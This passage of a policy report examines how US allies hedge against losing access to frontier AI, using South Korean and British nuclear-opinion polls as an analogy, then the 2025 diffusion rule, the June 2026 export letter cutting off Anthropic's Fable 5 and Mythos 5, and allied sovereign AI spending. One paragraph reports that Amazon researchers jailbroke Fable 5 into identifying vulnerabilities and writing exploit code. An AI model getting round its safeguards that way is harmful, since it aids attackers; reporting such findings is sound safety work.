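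In 2021 she ran a similar experiment on 1,233 people in Britain. Because Britain already has nuclear weapons, she asked about investing more in them. Respondents imagined a Russian attack on a NATO member. Approval was 36% when officials thought American nuclear retaliation was very likely, 33% when they thought it very unlikely, and 30% when they expected a conventional response. These differences are small, and in the simplest version of her analysis the main effect was not statistically significant even at the lenient 10% level. It was significant at the usual 5% level only after she adjusted for respondents' views on foreign policy. Only about 4% of the reasons supporters gave mentioned avoiding American escalation. The experiment is weak evidence that reassurance backfires, but it also provides no evidence that reassurance reduced the demand for weapons.

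### Trusting the protector and wanting the bomb

Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Preventive Nuclearization*, challenged Sukin's explanation most directly. They pointed out that she had sampled few older people, although more than a quarter of the population was 60 or over. In a 2023 poll of 1,008 South Koreans with a representative spread of ages, two-thirds feared the alliance might entangle their country in irrelevant disputes, but those who feared this were no more likely than others to want a bomb.

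They did reproduce the odd relationship between trust in the United States and support for a South Korean bomb. People who expected the United States to retaliate with nuclear weapons were about 8 percentage points more likely to support a South Korean bomb. Those who thought the 2023 Washington Declaration was an adequate response to the North Korean threat were about 16 points more likely to do so. These are correlations, so trust may not be the cause. Someone who regards nuclear weapons as a normal part of defence may both expect Washington to use them and want Seoul to have some.

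Kim and Jeong think worries about the future explain support for a South Korean bomb. Support was about 8 points higher among people who thought the alliance was losing significance as the United States declined relative to China, and about 8 points higher among those who expected trouble on the peninsula in ten years. Seeing North Korea as a military threat today made no difference. On this account, South Koreans trust the current promise but support building a bomb because they doubt the promise will last and a bomb takes years to build.

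That suggests correcting the decision rule so that an ally deciding whether to build a frontier model gives more weight to p, the chance of a cut-off, at the time the model would be ready than to p this year. A friendly administration in Washington may do little to change the later estimate. Kim and Jeong add that threats of abandonment stop working on an ally that expects to lose protection whatever it does.

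### What the polls ask

The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, reported record support of 76.2% for a national nuclear bomb in *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2025* (2025). It attributed the increase partly to North Korean provocations and partly to eroding trust in the American nuclear umbrella. The next year's results fit the second explanation badly. In *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose from 48.9% to 59.1%, but support for a bomb also rose, to 80%. The rise in support is barely larger than sampling error, but support did not fall despite the large recovery in trust.

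Other pollsters get lower figures. Gallup Korea put support for nuclear armament at 65% in late August 2026 (The Korea Times, *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament*, 2026). Even among people who did not believe North Korea would start a war, 58% were in favour. The polls differ in wording and in whether they offer a "don't know" option, so the 15-point gap from Asan's February figure does not show that opinion shifted.

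Naming the costs has a larger effect on support. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, described in The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*, support fell from 60% to 36 or 37% once the question mentioned sanctions. But when Sukin told supporters that sanctions were certain, 72% of them kept their view. She was asking them to abandon an answer they had just given, which probably makes people more likely to stick to it than a new question does.

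| Poll | When and how many | What respondents considered | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute | March 2025, 1,000 | A national bomb | 76.2% |
| Asan Institute | February 2026, 1,000 | A national bomb | 80% |
| Asan Institute | Same poll | The same, with international sanctions | 63% |
| Asan Institute | Same poll | The same, with American troops leaving | 52.2% |
| Gallup Korea, in The Korea Times | August 2026, 1,001 | Possessing nuclear weapons independently | 65% |
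| East Asia Institute, in Kim and Jeong | 2023, 1,008 | A bomb if the North Korean nuclear threat persists | 58.5% |
| Seoul National University, in The Korea Daily | 1,785 | A bomb, accepting the costs | 37% |

One series behaves as the conventional theory predicts. According to The Korea Daily's *Support for South Korea’s nuclear armament grows as confidence in U.S. waning*, support for nuclear armament was 69.6% in 2022, fell to 58.5% in 2023 after the Washington Declaration, and rebounded to 71.4% in 2024. This appears to be the same series that Kim and Jeong analysed for 2023, when the people who thought best of the declaration were the keenest on a bomb. The declaration may have lowered support across the whole population while people who think in nuclear terms still approved of both the declaration and a bomb. If so, a survey taken at one moment is a poor guide to the effect of a new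 promise. The fall also lasted only a year, which makes it a weak basis for policy.

### Publics and governments

Asan's polls have found majority support for a national bomb since 2010, never below 54.8%, but no South Korean government in that time has announced a weapons programme. Policymakers and their advisers are more cautious than the public. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed South Korea's "strategic elites". Only 34% favoured a national bomb and 13% were uncertain, according to Perry World House's *Breaking Bad*. The other 53% were opposed, but about half of them would change their minds if the American commitment failed, for example through a withdrawal of ground troops. Elite support would then rise from about a third to about three-fifths.

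The Cha and Asan surveys both asked about American troops leaving, with opposite effects on public support for nuclear weapons. Support fell by 28 points when Asan presented the withdrawal as a consequence of getting the weapons, and rose when Cha presented it as something Washington might do anyway. Cutting off AI access could likewise deter or provoke an ally, depending on whether the ally thinks its own behaviour caused the cut-off.

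Asan's results also show that an ally can judge different aspects of the alliance differently at the same time. In 2026, 97.1% of respondents supported the alliance, and they rated the United States at 5.90 out of 10 but President Trump at only 2.91. Over the year in which confidence in nuclear protection rose by 10 points, the share who called the United States their most important security partner fell by 10 points, to 64%. Depending on which measure they used, an observer could conclude that trust was recovering or collapsing.

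British polls cited by Sukin show how quickly opinion of the United States can change. In April 2020 only 28% of Britons trusted it to act responsibly in the world, but its favourability in Britain rose by 23 points between spring 2020 and spring 2021, as the presidency passed from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The polls measure goodwill more than trust, and because they predate Trump's second term and the June 2026 order, they don't measure European trust today.

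### Asking the same questions about AI

A statistical study of allied AI programmes could draw on far more variation than the nuclear studies, because researchers can measure AI spending, computing power and staff every year in every allied country, whereas they can count a bomb only as built or not built. They would still have only one case in which access to a frontier model was cut off, and wealth, industrial ambition and good access would still tend to occur in the same countries.

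An experiment like Sukin's would be easier to run. Researchers could tell some respondents that Washington is very likely to keep American models available and others that it is unlikely to, then ask both groups whether their government should train its own. The question should include what training would cost, since Korean support for a bomb changed so much when pollsters named the drawbacks. The sample should include officials as well as the public.

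Sukin's result is a good reason not to assume that the reassured group would want a national model less, although her explanation does not fully apply to AI, because a more dependable AI supplier does not raise the risk of nuclear war on the customer's soil. The nearest equivalent is probably surveillance, since the more an ally relies on a dependable foreign model, the more of its government's questions pass through another country's computers. People who mind that would still want a national model however firmly Washington promised access.

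## Who got access to frontier AI models in 2025 and 2026

For four months in 2025, the United States had a published scheme for ranking other countries' access to AI. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January, a week before leaving office. The Trump administration withdrew it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. Since then, the US government and AI companies have decided access case by case, mostly through private letters and company announcements.

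### Eighteen favoured allies

The scheme, usually called the AI diffusion rule, covered exports of advanced chips and some model weights, and put countries into three groups. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a law firm's summary, lists the eighteen in the top group. They were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and twelve European countries (Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden). Companies could export chips to these countries with almost no restrictions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under tight controls. For all other countries, the government would normally approve chip exports until a country reached its quota, then refuse them.

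The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the top group as the other Five Eyes members, countries with key roles in making AI, and close NATO allies. But the middle group included 19 of the 31 NATO members besides the United States, among them Poland, Turkey and the Baltic states, and 17 of the EU's 27 members. A data centre in Poland would have counted against a national quota that did not apply to Germany.

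The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from the control. Companies headquartered in the United States or a top-group country could still install their weights in data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries.

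Even the eighteen favoured countries would have ranked below the United States, because an American company that wanted a single permit to build data centres around the world would have had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States. But the rule did not restrict hosted access, so a Polish hospital could have kept using an American model over the internet, whatever group Poland was in.

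When the Trump administration withdrew the rule, it objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and promised a replacement (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The withdrawal also removed the planned legal category for model weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. Thirteen months later, officials used a private letter to restrict a model.

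### Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to sell it to the public and gave access only to a selected group, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* were all American and included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, evaluated the model that month.

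Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it said it had worked with the US government and others beforehand, but presented the choice as its own. It picked organisations whose software would do enormous damage if attackers got into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That criterion favours countries whose companies maintain software used worldwide, and these may not be the closest allies. The new partners also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

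President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also orders a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before anyone else gets it, and the developer and the government then choose the other early users together. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that lobbying had cut the preview from 90 days.

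The order does not mention allied governments. The organisations it singles out for help, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, are American. It also rules out reading its framework as a mandatory licensing scheme for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two new models.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners and Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The company immediately needed a licence to let any foreign person use either model, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which cited a Bloomberg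 story.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It privately tells one company that certain exports now need a licence, and it takes effect at once. BIS usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to everybody, often after inviting comments. According to Just Security, a legal site, the government had used "is informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never for access to an AI model.

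Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the other covers goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision is an obvious reason to bar Canadians from access.

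Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered a French student in Boston but not an American tourist in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have let the student through and stopped the tourist. To exclude only foreigners, as the government had decided, Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship or residence status in real time, and it had no way to do that. With little choice, it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans.

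Anthropic's inability to separate foreign users from Americans may have helped allies, because the order also hit American customers and so had powerful domestic opponents from the first day. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users next time, a similar order could exempt Americans, and far fewer people in Washington would object.

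The letter's legality is doubtful. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as something other than an export, provided no code or technology was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked this power. The government's best argument is that access eventually transfers the technology through distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review found this unconvincing, because BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct that code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, found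 the legal basis at least plausible.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June. A win in court might not protect allies for long, because Congress could grant the missing power.

### The security case and its critics

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was the first to give the administration's account. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government acted reluctantly. The partner turned out to be Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

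Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, a reference to reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said that no such review was necessary. State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications but did not have to approve the letter. The procedure did not require anyone to consult the State Department, where allies normally take their complaints.

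Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including one of its own smaller models and China's Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter calling for an end to the controls. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard and what it would take to lift the restriction. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of chips with serial numbers.

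Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes a disagreement over how to judge a model's danger. Anthropic asked whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new, whereas a government can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if similar models are already available. Hoefer thinks the broader approach deserves consideration because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. That argument is strong for model weights but weaker for hosted access, which Washington withdrew within hours, although it could not recall the answers people had already received.

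The jailbreak is also a poor explanation for restricting Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't help users of Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted partners. Concern about who those partners were would explain the restriction better. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. Some people suspected a grudge instead. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use, and its head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order.

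There is little public evidence of an emergency. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testers examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both sets extraordinarily strong. The government may have had classified evidence of an emergency, but allies estimating the chance of another cut-off could not see it.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the letter lobbying the White House to restore British access. An anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide rather than to one country. No country got its own exemption.

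Britain had an unusually good claim to keep its access to Fable 5, because AISI had helped test the model's safeguards before launch. Britain still lost access over a safety concern, along with every other foreign country.

The immediate damage was probably small. TNW wrote that British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept running. Politicians reacted mainly to the precedent. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called access to AI capability the central question for national security and defence. At that week's G7 summit, where leaders also discussed a scheme for trusted partners, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown with the 2008 financial crisis, when too many institutions had relied on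 the same thing.

### What came back, and to whom

Accounts of how the cut-off ended contradict each other, mainly because lifting a licence requirement does not switch a model back on.

On 26 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which allowed it to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. The letter also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described Anthropic's "most powerful models" as back online on a limited basis, but according to the same report, only Mythos 5 was. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

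On 30 June he withdrew the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned the next day for users everywhere. Mythos 5 was available again only to the American organisations approved on 26 June, although Anthropic announced that access to both models was "now restored". The company was still working with the government to restore access for its other American partners and its foreign ones.

No export control therefore kept Mythos 5 from allies after 30 June. Anthropic was choosing whom to supply, in consultation with officials who could reimpose the controls. In return for the lifting of the controls, the company had promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane, a law firm, notes that the precise terms are secret and that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls.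 Anthropic thus had good reason not to supply foreigners faster than the US government wanted. It is only a suspicion that officials delayed access for any particular ally, but Semafor reported that the US government had objected to one Glasswing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, as too close to China.

OpenAI went through a milder version of this without any public order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quoted a European Commission spokesman on 1 July as saying that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, while it was still negotiating for access to Mythos.

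### Britain and the EU change places

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model for testing before launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to the report, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. TNW had not verified the story when it published *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* cites an insider who confirmed that the institute did not have the model.

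Anthropic has given no reason for reportedly withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the UK's safety testing body. British officials suspect that American companies are turning protectionist to please the White House. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more of this because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed British rules on online speech. None of them offered evidence about how Anthropic made its decision. The British government pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, which counts against the theory that American companies share a general policy of withholding models.

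On 10 September the European Commission confirmed that the EU agency ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have version 5.1. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission to demand access, and a parliamentary committee had invited Anthropic to a hearing, which the company declined, citing short notice. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models. According to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, the Commission has not said whether this pressure or its new powers made a difference. Neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and the safeguards could change the results considerably.

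NATO has access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Techzine lists it among the roughly 200 organisations in Anthropic's Glasswing. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, reported in November that NATO operators had built and deployed AI agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month. Unlike the diffusion rule, an arrangement with NATO as a whole does not divide its members into two groups. But it may do little for a member's own cyber agency if only NATO's staff can use the models.

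### How long allies waited

| Model and first users' access | Ally | Ally's access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | AISI | April | Under a month |
| Fable 5, 9 June | All allied customers | 9 June | None, but off from 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5, 9 June | ENISA | Confirmed 10 September | 93 days |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | AISI | Not before release | Not public |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | ENISA | Not by 10 September | At least 9 days |
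| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | AISI | Before release | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | ENISA | By about 10 September | About a week |

ENISA waited 93 days for Mythos by the like-for-like comparison in the table, but the wait is longer when counted from other dates. It was 156 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, though that figure compares two different models. It was 101 days from the report on 1 June that the agency would get access, which measures how long the promise took to keep.

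The American order was in force for 18 of those 93 days. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that the two sides argued for months about the nature and scope of ENISA's access. Most of the delay therefore came, at least formally, from a negotiation between a company and a foreign agency. American organisations on Lutnick's list got permission to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, 76 days before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access.

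Anthropic released Mythos 5 63 days after Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5. Because of the 93-day lag, ENISA received Mythos 5 when its successor was already nine days old. If both the lag and the release schedule continued, ENISA would always be at least one model behind. The lag of about a week for OpenAI's models has no such effect. In September 2026, the EU was therefore on a lower tier at Anthropic and close to the top at OpenAI, while Britain's institute, which had been ahead of ENISA at both companies, had lost its early access to Anthropic's newest model. Neither change followed from a published American policy towards Britain or the EU.

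### Findings instead of models

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments, and that they had told the US government and limited access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team in contact with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause.

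It is unclear whether anyone told allied governments what the weaknesses are. Allied banks and ministries rely on much of the same cryptography as American ones, so they need to know too. Britain has the best claim to hear about them, because the UKUSA agreement obliges the NSA to share the results of codebreaking and, more loosely, its methods. But the people who wrote it in the 1940s were thinking of discoveries by government agencies, and it is hard to say how it applies to a discovery made by a company's AI model. If the NSA passes the findings on through its usual channels, Britain might receive them in full, while Germany and Japan, as third parties, might receive less or nothing.

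An ally may not notice that a finding has been withheld, as it would with a model. Every customer saw Fable 5 disappear, and within days Starmer was asking for it back. A government that does not know which cipher is weak cannot ask for the details and has no particular reason to look for a replacement.

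## What allies are building and what it costs

Many governments were building their own AI capacity well before the June 2026 cut-off, and most of what they are building runs on American chips, so it is hard to say how much of the spending is a hedge against Washington.

### Counting the projects

The fullest count of sovereign AI projects is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. To be included, a project needs a material public contribution, an explicit aim of advancing a national interest through domestic AI, and a formal instrument such as a law, contract or memorandum of understanding. Where the budget is public, the government must put in at least $2 million for computing infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The index excludes the United States and China, as well as contracts that merely buy commercial AI for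 routine use.

The low thresholds let poorer countries qualify, but they make the count a poor measure of scale, because a regional language model and a national supercomputer each count once. The money totals are also flawed because they add announced plans to signed contracts and money already spent.

The April 2026 version of the index had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Consensus Drift, the newsletter of Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index. The August update had 184 projects in 67 countries. Its data stop at the end of June, 18 days after the order to Anthropic, so almost all of them cover what governments did before the order. Chavez reported in Lawfare that the number of projects more than tripled between 2024 and January 2026. New projects then fell from 51 in the second half of 2025 to 41 in the first half of 2026, according to CNAS's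 *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The figures for the second half of 2026 will be the first that could show whether governments reacted to the cut-off.

The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. Of the two, only Japan has a defence treaty with the United States. The UAE has spent the most, and much of the money has bought better access to American technology. The American company Oracle operates one of its projects, a "sovereign AI cloud" in Abu Dhabi with a budget of $3.54 billion. The UAE also trains its own Falcon models, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a place close to the frontier.

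About half of all sovereign AI projects have an American partner. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April and August versions, though some governments may not have named their suppliers.

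CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves an ally's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. That is right, but depending on American chips is safer for the ally than depending on hosted access. Washington can end hosted access within hours, but chips already installed in Germany, for example, would keep running if it blocked further sales. The ally would then have a few years to adjust before the chips became obsolete.

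Most governments building a model start from someone else's open-weight model and train it further on local data. Of the 25 national projects that name their starting point, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. By June 2026 another 21 projects were training models from scratch, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and CNAS says that fear of being cut off is one reason. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion weights, against 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and the adapted model translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's larger models.

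### Seven allied programmes

The European Union's InvestAI programme, launched in early 2025, aims to raise €200 billion of public and private money. Part of the money would start four or five "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. In November 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). If each has 100,000 chips, the seven would have 700,000 in total. Colossus 2, a single SpaceXAI site, already has 550,000, and the company plans to reach a million.

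France is the furthest along, mainly because of Mistral, a private company founded in Paris in 2023. Mistral trains its own models from scratch and publishes the weights of many of them, and other governments have built on its models. At a summit in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French data centres. After the June cut-off, he warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Mistral's models can replace American ones for drafting and translation, which puts France at step 3, an independent capability, for that work, but they cannot replace Mythos 5 for finding software flaws.

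Germany has the most powerful public supercomputer of the seven, JUPITER, which started full service in 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. But Germany has no developer like Mistral. Its best-known candidate, Aleph Alpha, stopped competing on large general models in 2024 because of the expense. The German government committed $206.6 million to AI contracts and grants in 2024, 40% of its total since 2013, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025.

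Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. In April 2026 the government began a £500 million programme to back domestic AI firms, and in June it followed with a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes a national supercomputer for 2030. A consortium of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI and plans to release it in late 2026. The consortium's work and most of the other British plans were under way before the June order.

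Japan's totals are large partly because they include semiconductors. In late 2024 the government promised more than ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI by 2030, and it subsidises domestic cloud companies' purchases of Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the approach as selective, because Japan keeps domestic models and computing as a fallback without trying to leave global supply chains.

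South Korea has been the most systematic ally in building models. In 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to compete at training national models from scratch. The team led by SK Telecom released A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights that anyone may download and use commercially. Training took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips, and the model's technical report lists reducing reliance on foreign proprietary models as one purpose. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. For work in Korean, the country is close to step 3.

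Canada committed C$2 billion to domestic computing power in its 2024 budget. It also has Cohere, a Toronto company that trains models for business customers, but the country's public supercomputers are much smaller than JUPITER.

| Ally | Money announced | Main computing power | Models trained | Step on the hedging scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €200bn target, including private money | Gigafactories, still planned | Members' own | 2, through its members |
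| France | €109bn, mostly private | State supercomputers and private centres | Mistral's family | 3 for everyday work, 2 for cyber |
| Germany | $206.6m of public money in 2024 | JUPITER, about 24,000 chips | Smaller models | 2 |
| Britain | £2bn, £500m and £1.1bn, which may overlap | Isambard-AI, about 5,400 chips | National model due in late 2026 | 2 |
| Japan | Over ¥10tn by 2030, including chip factories | Subsidised domestic clouds | Smaller models | 2 |
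| South Korea | Not disclosed for A.X K1 | Over 260,000 chips ordered | A.X K1 and its rivals | 2, close to 3 in Korean |
| Canada | C$2bn | Public centre planned | Cohere's family | Between 1 and 2 |

Nearly everything in the table predates the cut-off. The clearest addition since then is Europe's move from four or five gigafactories to seven, and when EU leaders discussed them in November, they talked mainly about economic growth. By the test for whether a lower tier "drove" an ally to build, the June order has not yet driven any of the seven allies to build.

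### Sharing the bill

Several allies are trying to split the cost of shared systems. EuroHPC, a joint European undertaking, already buys supercomputers for its members, and the gigafactories would extend that model. Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent in Oslo on 12 November 2026 to explore joint testing of powerful AI systems and secure hosting for public-sector computing (Teige 2026, *Norway and Britain’s AI Pact*).

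A statement of intent is a modest step, but testing is a sensible place to start because two governments can share the results without agreeing on whose companies get the contracts. Disagreement over contracts did much to delay Galileo, and it is harder to avoid with a frontier model because someone has to host the chips and employ the engineers.

### The price of the frontier

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Chips make up half to two-thirds of the cost of developing a model, and research staff a quarter to a half.

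A computing cluster costs more than any single training run on it. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid, compared with about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion, and its chips lose value quickly as better ones arrive. European industrial users also pay roughly twice as much for electricity as American ones, and a new grid connection can take years.

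A latecomer also has to grow faster than the leaders to catch up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else.

Hiring may be the allies' best opportunity. Few people have trained a frontier model, and their know-how is hard to buy. But Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone. More of them are available to Paris, London and Toronto, if those cities have good enough computers to keep them.

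### What Anthropic's figures mean for a latecomer

In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that suggest frontier models can take less computing power to train than previously thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The 2025 diffusion rule would have controlled a closed model's weights only from that threshold up, so it would not have covered most of these models.

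Allies already own machines that can perform 10^26 operations. A chip like those in JUPITER does at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 to $210 million at an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour.

| Machine | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations, with no other users |
|---|---|---|
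| The cluster behind A.X K1 | 1,536 | About 5 years |
| Isambard-AI | About 5,400 | About 18 months |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | About 4 months |
| One planned gigafactory | 100,000 | About 1 month |

On paper, Germany could run a training job of this size by devoting all of JUPITER to it for four months. South Korea has done nothing near that scale. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active weight for each token (text fragment) in the training data. For South Korea's A.X K1, which has 33 billion active weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, this gives 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of Anthropic's figure.

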